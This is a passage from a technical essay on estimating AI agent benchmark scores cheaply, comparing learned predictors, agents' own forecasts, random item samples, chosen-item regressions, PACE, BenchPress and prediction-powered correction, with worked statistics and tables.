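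The closest thing to a warning from agent search is a HotpotQA search by Trirat and colleagues, in which their predictor led to a worse workflow than random numbers did. The search may have exploited the predictor's errors, but ordinary inaccuracy on an unseen benchmark would also explain the result. Nobody has yet shown an agent search drifting step by step away from a predictor's training data. It could happen in AgentSwift, which trains its value model only once and then uses it to judge newly written components.

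### Three defences

The simplest way to guard against a misleading prediction is to run several of the top-ranked candidates on the benchmark. With ten candidates and a correlation of 0.45 between predicted and actual scores, taking the top prediction gains 0.69σ. Running the top three and keeping the best gains about 1.26σ, if the runs measure the scores accurately. Running all ten would gain 1.54σ, so three runs recover most of the gain lost by relying on the prediction alone.

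The winner's measured score will still be a little too high, because the team selects again when it chooses among the finalists. If three finalists are equally good and each solves half of the items, the winner's score will be about 6 points too high with 50 items and about 2 points too high with 500. To get an accurate score, the team has to test the winner on items that played no part in choosing it. Hu and Tang found that 64 such items removed the average bias from the gains their loops reported and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. In their tests, choosing a prompt on half of the items and confirming the choice on the other half did not produce better prompts, so fresh items mainly make the score more accurate.

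A team can also retrain the predictor on the designs that the search selects, where its errors matter most. *YOLO-NAS-Bench* (2026), a study of networks that detect objects in images, trained a predictor on 1,000 networks and then improved its rankings with a "self-evolving" procedure. A search guided by the improved predictor found four networks that, after full training, had a better combination of speed and accuracy than the official models. AgentSwift already records a real score for one new agent per round, so retraining its value model would need no extra runs.

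The remaining defence is to subtract a penalty for unfamiliarity, so that the search maximizes

prediction − λ × distance from the nearest training design

where λ sets the size of the penalty. One of the WingBench agents came up with this rule itself. Its first two wings had predicted ratios of 32.8 and 35.7, but the simulations gave 32.1 and 33.2, so most of the predicted improvement was false. It then added a penalty with a λ of about 5, and its next two wings both scored 33.4. That is a small gain from a penalty based on two results, and it says little about how well the rule works in general.

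Too much caution can also make an agent miss unfamiliar designs that really are better. Another WingBench agent built its own additional predictors, and their low estimates helped discourage it from testing a family of wings. When it did test one, the simulation gave 24.89, almost exactly the original predictor's 24.85 and well above the agent's own estimate of 22.91.

### Agents that predict their own results

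An agent may also make the prediction itself. *ArchEval v0.5* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 20 problems in computer hardware design, such as deciding which data a processor's cache should discard. In the hardest setting, the agents could not use a simulator, so they had to write their own performance models, use them to compare candidate designs, and predict the result of the design they submitted.

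| Agent's language model | Problems with a prediction | Designs overestimated | Typical (median) error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20 of 20 | 65% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 17 of 20 | 82% | 96% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 16 of 20 | 100% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9 of 20 | 100% | 81% |

The 65% figure is for GPT-5.5 alone and is weak evidence of bias. It means 13 of 20 designs, and 20 fair coin flips would split at least that unevenly about a quarter of the time. If every prediction in the table could be checked, the four agents together overestimated 52 of 62 designs, or 84%, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

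Overestimation did practical harm. Of 80 submitted designs, 56 ran and met all the requirements, but 31 of those performed worse than the standard design they were meant to beat. In 19 cases, the agent had predicted an improvement but the simulator measured a loss.

Selection error probably contributed, because an agent that compares several candidates tends to submit an overrated one. But many of the performance models were also wrong. For one communication problem, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite predicted 25,800 cycles for its design and 26,000 for the standard one. In the simulator, its design took 218,500 cycles and the standard one took 5,240. GPT-5.5's performance models ranked designs only slightly better than chance, with a median Kendall's tau of 0.20, which corresponds to about 60% of pairs in the right order.

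The same agents did much better when they could test designs as they worked. When GPT-5.5 received repeated simulator results, its designs were on average 1.74 times as good as the standard ones, compared with 1.21 times without those results. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the figure fell from 1.68 with the results to 0.61 without them. This suggests that an agent's own forecast is a poor reason to skip a test. It doesn't show how accurate a trained predictor of agent scores would be, because these agents were designing hardware and had no table of past scores to learn from.

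### Labels from older models

Predictors also become less accurate as language models improve. FLORA-Bench's main labels come from GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. AgentSwift's search also used GPT-4o-mini, though Li and colleagues do not state which model produced the value model's labels. The models of late 2026 are far stronger, so a predictor trained on GPT-4o-mini labels will tend to predict scores that are much too low for them.

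A constant shift would be easy to correct. The ranking may change too, and the finished designs that Li and colleagues moved to other models give some idea of how much. These are the scores on MATH:

| Design found by | With GPT-4o-mini | With DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSwift | 0.628 | 0.916 |
| MaAS | 0.597 | 0.874 |
| AFlow | 0.562 | 0.881 |
| AgentSquare | 0.556 | 0.852 |

A predictor that matched every GPT-4o-mini score exactly would be about 30 points too low for DeepSeek-V3, with an R² of about −164. It would still rank the designs correctly, except for reversing MaAS and AFlow. That is encouraging for choosing between designs, but the comparison covers only four of them, and both models date from 2024.

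The components that help may change over a longer period. Many older designs add planning or self-criticism because weak models rarely do these things well unprompted. WingBench tested such additions on agents that used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and could already write and run their own analysis code. After four simulations at medium load, wings from agents made to follow a planning procedure had an average ratio of 29.3, compared with 29.8 for agents made to write reflections and 31.1 for agents free to work as they liked. The differences at the other loads were small or uncertain. A predictor that had learned to give higher scores to agents with planning steps would have picked the wrong agent at medium load, although wing design is very different from the benchmarks used to train the predictors.

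Neither Li and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested a predictor on a newer model than the one used to produce its labels. Zhang and colleagues experimented with four models, but they trained new predictors for each one. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* comes closer by testing on left-out models, but it does not specifically test prediction from older models to newer ones.

A team could roughly check the old predictions by running ten designs with its new model and comparing the scores. The average difference would show how far to shift the predictions. The predicted ranking would be harder to judge, because a Spearman correlation of 0.80 from ten designs has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.34 to 0.95.

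### Faults inherited from the benchmark

A predictor learns to forecast the scores the benchmark's grader records, including the grader's mistakes. Suppose design X solves 70% of the items, but the grader rejects a fifth of its correct answers because of their format, so X scores 56%. Design Y solves 60%, and the grader rejects only 2% of its correct answers, so Y scores about 59%. A perfect predictor of recorded scores will rank Y above X. Testing the predictor on held-out results cannot reveal the problem, because the same grader produced them.

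The agent benchmark WingBench had faults of this kind. During its longest agent runs, ten of 960 evaluations failed because the grading service broke down before the simulation began. The benchmark recorded them as unsuccessful and counted them against the agents, which broke its own rules. Yang and colleagues later regraded the five wings involved. Three received valid scores, and one of those scores was better than any its agent had obtained during the run.

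The simulation's settings cause a larger problem. Before simulating a wing, the software must divide the surrounding space into a mesh of small cells, and it often fails. Yang and colleagues retried 1,913 wings that had failed at this step. Only one succeeded under the original settings, but 605 succeeded when the mesh had 129 layers of cells instead of 81. Nearly a third of these failures evidently depended on the settings, although a successful mesh does not guarantee that the simulation will finish. A predictor trained on the original records would treat all 1,913 as bad wings.

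Contamination, where a language model has seen a benchmark's items during its own training, also affects the labels. The five datasets behind FLORA-Bench had been public for about three years or more when GPT-4o-mini was released, so the model may have memorized some answers. If so, a predictor would learn that those items are easy and overestimate success on new items of the same kind. Zhang and colleagues removed items that nearly every workflow solved, which probably eliminated some of the memorized ones.

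The design description can be wrong. In one ArchEval run, the agent's document described a simple method of branch prediction (guessing which instructions a processor will run next), but its code used a more complex one. A predictor relying on the document would link the measured score to a design that never ran. This is one reason to give predictors the code as well as a summary.

### What a mistake costs

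In a search, all these errors do limited harm as long as the finalists are tested on a sound benchmark. For example, overrating an ALFWorld agent wastes one $60 run. If the benchmark is faulty, that run will not reveal the mistake.

A prediction published in place of a measured score may never be checked. Readers will compare it with other agents' measured scores, and selection error will rank it too high. Anyone who publishes a prediction should therefore label it as one and give the typical error for designs chosen in the same way, since the error over all designs will be too small. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* proposes a formal version of this, in which a "licence" to use predictions depends on checking the designs the predictor chooses. In its main test, each licence took 120 checks, which would cost $7,200 at $60 each. That is twice the price of an ordinary 60-agent search,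 so the approach only makes sense for a predictor that a team will use many times. A licence for one objective also does not automatically cover another.

The risk is greatest in safety decisions, because choosing the version with the highest predicted safety favours versions whose safety the predictor overestimates. Suppose a developer has ten versions of an agent that behave safely in 90% of test situations on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points between versions, and a rule requires 95%. A predictor whose estimates have a correlation of 0.45 with the real figures would, on average, give the version it ranks highest about 96.8%, so that version would pass. Its real figure would be about 91.4%, so it would behave unsafely in 8.6% of situations rather than the 3.2% the developer expected. This can happen without any intent to cheat if the developer picks the version that looks safest.

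Developers also have less reason to skip the measurement when deciding whether to release an agent. The decision concerns one finished agent rather than hundreds of candidates, and a full run of the safety benchmark Risky-Bench costs about $1,000 even at the highest listed prices. Developers can reasonably use a prediction to help decide which situations to test first.

### When full evaluation is unaffordable

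Teams often cannot run every candidate design. Without predictions, they must choose at random, rely on someone's intuition or consider far fewer designs. Even the predictor with a correlation of 0.45 beats a random choice, and it takes almost no compute to use once it exists.

WingBench shows how large the benefit can be when tests take a lot of computation. One of its optimizers used only its 32 simulations, with no learned predictor. At medium load, it found a valid wing in seven of ten runs, and those wings had an average lift-to-drag ratio of 17.0. The optimizer that combined predictions with simulation results found a valid wing in all ten runs, with an average ratio of 33.0. It also used a different search method and started with 62 earlier simulation results, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the predictor. Still, this was the most successful numerical method at that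 load, and it used the same predictor that had led another search to wings that mostly failed.

The difference came from how the search used its few real tests. A team with money for only five benchmark runs could do the same. It could use predictions to narrow hundreds of designs to a handful, run two or three of them, retrain or adjust the predictor, and use the remaining runs to test the designs it then ranks highest. If the team cannot afford even one full run, it can still use the ranking to decide what to build, but it should not quote the predicted score as the agent's performance.

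## When is it better to run a small part of the benchmark?

A team that cannot afford to run a full benchmark can often afford to run a tenth of it. A partial run costs more than a prediction, but it tests the new agent directly, so its accuracy does not depend on how closely the agent resembles those in a predictor's training data.

### A random sample of items

The simplest method is to draw n of the benchmark's N items at random, run the agent on them and report the share it solves. If the agent would solve a share p of all N items, the standard deviation of the error is

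√( p(1 − p)/n × (N − n)/(N − 1) )

For an agent that solves half of 500 items, the standard error of its score on a random sample is 6.7 percentage points with 50 items, 4.5 with 100 and 2.2 with 250. The lowest price Shi and colleagues found for the full SWE-bench Verified was $715, so a sample of 50 items would cost about $72.

Errors on real benchmarks are about this size. In *Random Is Almost Enough?*, Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026) drew 10,000 random samples of benchmark items at each sample size and compared the scores with those on the full benchmarks. On ten agent benchmarks, the mean absolute error was 5.5 points with 10% of the items, 3.7 with 20% and 1.8 with 50%. The 10% samples needed no training data and were about as accurate as AgentSwift's trained value model, which had an error of about 5.5 points only on familiar benchmarks and after learning from labelled designs.

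A single draw can still be unlucky. Language models tend to succeed and fail on the same items, so an easy sample raises all their scores at once. Ling and colleagues show that testing more models does not average this shared error away. If any two agents' results have a correlation of ρ across items, the standard deviation of the shared error approaches √ρ times that of one agent's error. With 50 of 500 items and an invented ρ of 0.3, that is 3.7 points, so about one draw in 20 would shift the agents' average score by more than 7 points.

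The same correlation helps when comparing agents, because the error they share cancels if they all run on the same items. In this example, the difference between two agents' scores has a standard deviation of 7.9 points if they run on the same sample and 9.5 if they run on separate ones. Close variants of one design probably agree on more items. If their ρ were 0.8, the standard deviation with the same sample would fall to 4.2 points.

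Ling and colleagues also propose BestRand, a way to avoid bad draws. It runs five "probe" models on a random pool of items four times the size of the intended sample. It then draws 128 candidate samples from the pool and keeps the one where the probes' scores are closest to their scores on the whole pool. When the sample was 10% of the items, BestRand lowered the average error on agent benchmarks from 5.5 points to 4.8.

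Using probes reduces the error, but may not reduce it enough to justify running them. On a 500-item benchmark, running 63 random items instead of 50 would reduce the error by about as much. The probes need 1,000 item runs and save 13 for each agent, so if a probe run costs as much as an agent run, the method starts to save money after about 77 agents. It makes more sense when the probes' results are already public.

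### Chosen items and a fitted regression

Item-level results from many earlier systems can make a small sample of items more informative. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) first chooses the items, then fits a regression that predicts the full score from the results on those items.

They begin with the item that gives the most information about the earlier models' full scores. Each later choice is the item with the highest value of

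I(item, full score) / average I(item, each item already chosen)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. If exactly the same models solve two items, the second adds nothing once the first is in the set, and the denominator counts against it. The regression then learns a weight for each chosen item and each pair of them. It includes a penalty on large weights, since the results of 30 models are too few to determine so many weights on their own.

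Bowyer and colleagues ran their main tests on two public leaderboards, one with 448 models on seven benchmarks and the other with about 80 models on six. The benchmarks consist of self-contained tasks such as exam questions and math problems, and the entries differ in their base model rather than in the design of an agent around it.

When the test models resembled the 30 source models, the method had the lowest error. Bowyer and colleagues then made the test harder by drawing the source models from the weaker half of the leaderboard and testing on the strongest 30%. They also tried an easier version with source models from the bottom 70%. The table shows the mean absolute error, in points, on the larger leaderboard's seven benchmarks with 10% of the items.

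| Method | Test models like the source models | Sources from bottom 50%, tested on top 30% | Sources from bottom 70%, tested on top 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen items with regression | 1.5 | 10.5 | 7.6 |
| Best of 10,000 random subsets, with regression | 1.9 | 10.4 | 7.6 |
| One representative item per cluster (Anchor Points) | 3.8 | 9.0 | 7.5 |
| Item response theory, which models ability and difficulty (gp-IRT) | 1.9 | 3.7 | 3.4 |
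| Random sample | 2.8 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Random sample corrected with predictions | 2.4 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

On stronger models, every method except the corrected sample did worse than a plain random sample. The rankings from chosen items with regression also got worse, with their Spearman correlation falling from 0.95 to 0.65 in the harder test, while the random sample's stayed at about 0.88.

Suppose, for example, that the source models score between 20% and 50%, and the method picks the items that best separate them. A model that scores 75% and one that scores 90% may both solve every chosen item, and the regression will then predict the same score for both, probably not far above 50%. A random sample includes the benchmark's hardest items in about the right proportion, so the two models can still get different scores on it.

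An unfamiliar model isn't necessarily harder to predict. When Bowyer and colleagues held out a whole family of models but kept source models of all strengths, the regression's error hardly changed, at 1.5 points. But Ling and colleagues found that a random sample of items beat all five methods they fitted on earlier results, under each of five kinds of shift, including new families, newer models and stronger models. The shift to stronger models matters most for a team whose new agent is meant to outperform all earlier ones, and both papers' results favour random items there.

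### Medium-difficulty items for ranking agents

Ndzomga's study of agent benchmarks varies the agent's design. It covers 33 scaffolds, but 23 of them come from one benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, and each of the other benchmarks has only two. The method keeps only the items that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved. Items that nearly every agent solves, or nearly every agent fails, cost money to run but are little help in ranking agents.

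This filter removed 44% to 70% of the items on the seven benchmarks where it could be used. On GAIA, it kept 82 of 165 items, saving a median of $70 per agent. Rankings on the remaining items had an average Spearman correlation of 0.93 with the full rankings when the test agents used a new scaffold, and 0.95 when they were newer than the agents used to choose the items. On an eighth benchmark, SciCode, only four of the 65 items had medium difficulty, too few for the method to work.

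Ndzomga considers random samples too variable to use. On Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, the correlation ranged from 0.54 to 0.96 depending on the draw. This is consistent with the results in favour of random sampling, which concern estimating scores rather than ranking agents. A random sample includes some problems that do not distinguish between the agents, but it gives an unbiased estimate of the full score. The filtered items rank agents well, but estimating an agent's full score from the share it solves requires a regression that may not suit a new scaffold. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has the most agents, random samples and filtered items ranked agents equally well on average.

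The filter needs past results, so Ndzomga suggests first running five to ten agents on the full benchmark, or about 15 for stable comparisons. Ten GAIA runs at the median price of $140 cost $1,400. The filter saves $70 on each later agent, so the team recovers that money after 20 agents. A big jump in capability can also make the chosen items too easy, and the team then has to run the full benchmark again and select new items.

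### Cheaper tests in place of agent tasks

Agents depend on skills such as reasoning, planning and following instructions, which ordinary question-and-answer tests also measure. *PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 items from such tests to predict scores on four agent benchmarks. At the paper's prices for Claude Sonnet 4.5, an item from SWE-bench Verified costs $1.19 and most of the simpler items cost about one cent.

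Song and colleagues start with a pool of roughly 60,000 items from 19 benchmarks. For each agent benchmark, they choose one group of items whose results agree best with the models' rankings on it, and a second group that also accounts for much of the variation between models across the whole pool. A regression on each group predicts the agent score, and the final score is a weighted average of the two predictions. They tested this on 14 models, leaving out one at a time and choosing the items again without it.

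| Agent benchmark | Mean absolute error | Spearman correlation | Pairs of models ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 5.8 points | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.1 points | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 2.2 points | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-Bench (writing software tests) | 5.1 points | 0.89 | 90% |
| Average | 3.8 points | 0.81 | 84% |

SWE-bench Verified has the smallest error but the worst ranking, probably because the models' scores on it are close together. The rankings are also uncertain because there are only 14 models. For the correlation of 0.67, Fisher's approximation gives a 95% interval of 0.22 to 0.89.

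Song and colleagues report that a random sample of agent tasks costs about 100 times as much as PACE for the same quality of prediction. That makes PACE attractive for a developer who wants to check a language model repeatedly during training. But it cannot help with the design of an agent. All 14 models ran in the same agent framework, and the cheap items go directly to the language model, so two agents built on the same model would get the same prediction even if their workflows differed.

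The choice of items also raises doubts about whether the method will work for new models. Of the 100 items chosen for SWE-bench Verified, 65 test image understanding, although the benchmark's task descriptions are text. Song and colleagues explain that these items separate the strongest models well. That may not hold for models later than these 14, and they recommend refitting the method as models change.

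### Filling the gaps in a table of known scores

Models already have published scores on many benchmarks, and researchers can use these to estimate the missing scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected 2,604 scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which covered 23.3% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Their method, BenchPress, predicts the rest.

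BenchPress first stretches out scores near 0 and 100 by converting each percentage s to ln(s / (100 − s)), and puts all benchmarks on a common scale. It then predicts the score of model m on benchmark b as

overall average + model's offset + benchmark's offset + u_m1 v_b1 + u_m2 v_b2

The first three terms correspond to the overall average, quality and difficulty in the earlier split of an agent's score. The last two approximate the fit between model and benchmark, using two numbers for each model (u) and two for each benchmark (v). Adding a third number for each made predictions of hidden scores worse.

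With half of each model's scores hidden, the median error on the hidden scores was 4.6 points, or 7.8% of the true score. The completed table ranked 84% of pairs of models correctly on the same benchmark, and 92% of pairs whose scores differed by at least five points. GPT-5.5 had a lower median error, 3.5 points, when given the models' names and the scores of five similar models. Without the names, its median error was 4.7 points, so it probably relied on what it had learned about the models in training.

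Zeng and Papailiopoulos also simulated the release of a new model. For each of 27 models, they revealed a few of its scores and predicted the rest using only those scores and earlier models' results. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. These medians are too low because they include the revealed scores as predictions with zero error. For a model with 25 scores, revealing ten means that ten errors are zero, so the median is the third smallest of the 15 real errors.

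Most scores in the table come from the models' own developers, who tested under varying conditions. The table also has only one row per model, in one standard configuration, so BenchPress cannot compare agent designs. An agent could in principle have its own row, but its first five scores would take five full benchmark runs. BenchPress also cannot predict scores on a new benchmark until several models have run on it.

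### Correcting predictions with a few real runs

A team need not choose between a predictor and a sample. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, describe a way to combine them known as prediction-powered inference, which is equivalent to a much older method from survey sampling. It needs a prediction for every item. Let f_j be the prediction for item j and y_j the agent's actual result. The estimated score is

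(average of f_j over all N items) + (average of y_j − f_j over the n items actually run)

Suppose the predictor gives an agent an average of 0.70 on a 500-item benchmark. The team runs 50 random items, and the agent solves 27 of them, for a score of 0.54. The predictor's average for those items was 0.66, so the agent scored 0.12 lower than predicted, and the corrected estimate for the full benchmark is 0.70 − 0.12 = 0.58. This is higher than the sample score of 0.54 because the sampled items had a lower average predicted score, meaning they were predicted to be harder than the benchmark as a whole.

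The estimate is unbiased even if the predictor is poor. Every item has the same chance, n/N, of being in a random sample, so on average over repeated draws, the sample's average error equals the average error on the whole benchmark. That error is ȳ − f̄, where ȳ is the agent's true score and f̄ is the average prediction over the whole benchmark. Adding f̄ gives f̄ + (ȳ − f̄) = ȳ, so the predictor's bias cancels.

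This argument requires predictions that do not depend on the sampled results. If the team trains the predictor on the same 50 items, its errors on them will be unusually small and the correction may be too weak. The team can avoid this by training on one half of the sample, correcting with the other, and then swapping the halves.

The sample must also be random. Kawano and colleagues demonstrate this with conversations that users had rated. They made rejected responses about twice as likely to be sampled as the others, then treated the sample as random. The average rating came out too low, and collecting more ratings did not correct it. Prediction-powered inference would not have corrected it either, because the predictor's errors on such a sample differ from its errors overall.

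### How many runs does the correction save?

A random sample's variance is (1/n − 1/N) × S_y², where S_y² is the variance of the agent's results across items. The correction replaces each result with an error, y_j − f_j. It is safer to multiply the predictions by a slope b first, so that the errors become y_j − b f_j. If S_f is the standard deviation of the predictions and r is their correlation with the results, the variance of these errors is

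S_y² + b² S_f² − 2 b r S_y S_f

This is smallest when b = r S_y / S_f. Putting that value of b into the formula gives

S_y² + r² S_y² − 2 r² S_y² = (1 − r²) S_y²

so the variance of the estimated score shrinks by a factor of 1 − r². Without the slope, the correction can do harm. If the predictions vary as much as the results and r is 0.45, using b = 1 gives a variance of (1 + 1 − 0.9) S_y², which is 10% more than with no predictor. A useless predictor has a best slope of zero, and the estimate is then the plain sample score.

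| Item-level correlation r | 1 − r² | Items needed to match 100 random items, very large benchmark | The same, 500-item benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.80 | 80 | 83 |
| 0.90 | 0.19 | 19 | 23 |

With a very large benchmark, the savings are about 20% and 81%. Both columns assume that the team knows the best slope in advance. Estimating the slope from the sample adds a small bias and some extra noise, which shrink as the sample grows.

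AgentSwift would not produce these savings, even though its correlations on M3ToolEval and on familiar benchmarks are the same two numbers. Its correlations measure how well it ranks designs by benchmark score, while r measures how well a predictor tells one agent's successes from its failures. AgentSwift predicts only one score for the whole benchmark. If that score is used for every f_j, the predictions cancel out of the formula and leave the raw sample score.

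Even item-level predictors usually can't reach a correlation of 0.90. In the earlier example with success chances of 80% and 20%, even the perfect predictor had an R² of only 0.36, or an r of 0.6, which gives a saving of 36%. Krsteski and Meyer's predicted difficulties had a correlation of 0.23 with true difficulties on new benchmarks. The same correlation with one agent's results would save about 5%.

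Bowyer and colleagues also tested the correction with better information, the results of 30 earlier models. For each new model, they trained a regression on the sampled items to predict the model's results from those of the earlier models, applied it to the remaining items, and then made the correction. Judged by squared error, the correction reduced the variance by about 27% when the new models resembled the earlier ones and by about 12% when they were stronger. The 12% reduction is within the uncertainty of the test, but unlike the regression on chosen items, the corrected estimate never became much worse.

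A whole-benchmark prediction can still be useful in a weighted average with the sample's score. Kawano and colleagues use such weights to combine noisy scores with a regression. If the prediction's error variance is σ² and the sample's is d, the sample gets a weight of σ² / (σ² + d). AgentSwift's typical error on familiar benchmarks was 7.5 points, and the score on a sample of 50 items out of 500 has a standard deviation of 6.7 points. The sample therefore gets a weight of 0.56, and the combined error is 5.0 points. On M3ToolEval, where AgentSwift's typical error was 13 points, the combined error would be 6.0 points. Unlike the item-level correction, this average keeps part of the predictor's bias, so it will still overrate a design that a search picked for its high predicted score.

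### Choosing a method

For one or two finished agents, a random sample is usually the best partial test because it needs no past results. It also gives a known margin of error, which often shows that a full run is needed. If two agents run the same 50 items and ρ is 0.3, a five-point gap between them is smaller than one standard deviation of the error.

Testing designs on a sample of the benchmark can also cost less than training a predictor in a search. A full ALFWorld evaluation costs $60, so running a tenth of it costs $6 per design. Testing 900 candidates would cost $5,400, compared with $13,200 for a predictor's 220 labels. Sampling is therefore cheaper for a single search, provided the benchmark is large enough for a tenth of it to be informative. The predictor becomes cheaper when several searches share its labels or when there are thousands of candidates.

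A sample also ranks candidates about as well on a new benchmark as on an old one. Suppose the candidates' true scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, and each candidate runs on the same 50 of 500 items, again with a ρ of 0.3. The measured scores will correlate at about 0.67 with the true ones, compared with AgentSwift's 0.45 on M3ToolEval. By the earlier formula, choosing the best of five candidates gains 0.77σ instead of 0.52σ, and testing all five takes half as much running as one full benchmark run. Because of selection error, the team should still measure the winner again on other items.

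| Method | Runs of the new system | What it can estimate | On a new benchmark | On stronger systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor that reads the design | None | Scores and rankings of agent designs | Spearman fell from 0.90 to 0.45 in AgentSwift, even with 30 new labels | No test on newer models than those behind the labels |
| Random sample | Any number of random items | The score of any agent | Works without past results | Still unbiased; error of 3.1 points against 2.8 |
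| Chosen items with regression | About 5–15% of items | Full scores; tested on base models | Needs item results from about 30 models first | Error rose from 1.5 to 10.5 points |
| Medium-difficulty items | 30–56% of items | Rankings of agents, including new scaffolds | Needs 5 to 15 full runs first | Rankings held for newer agents; a large jump requires new items |
| PACE | 100 cheap non-agent items | Scores of base models in one agent framework | Needs known scores from a set of models | No separate test; needs refitting |
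| BenchPress | A few full benchmarks, often already published | Other benchmark scores of base models | Needs scores from several models first | About 5 points for new releases with five known scores |
| Corrected random sample | Random items, plus a prediction for every item | The score of any agent | Still unbiased, but may save few runs | Error of 2.9 points against 2.4 |
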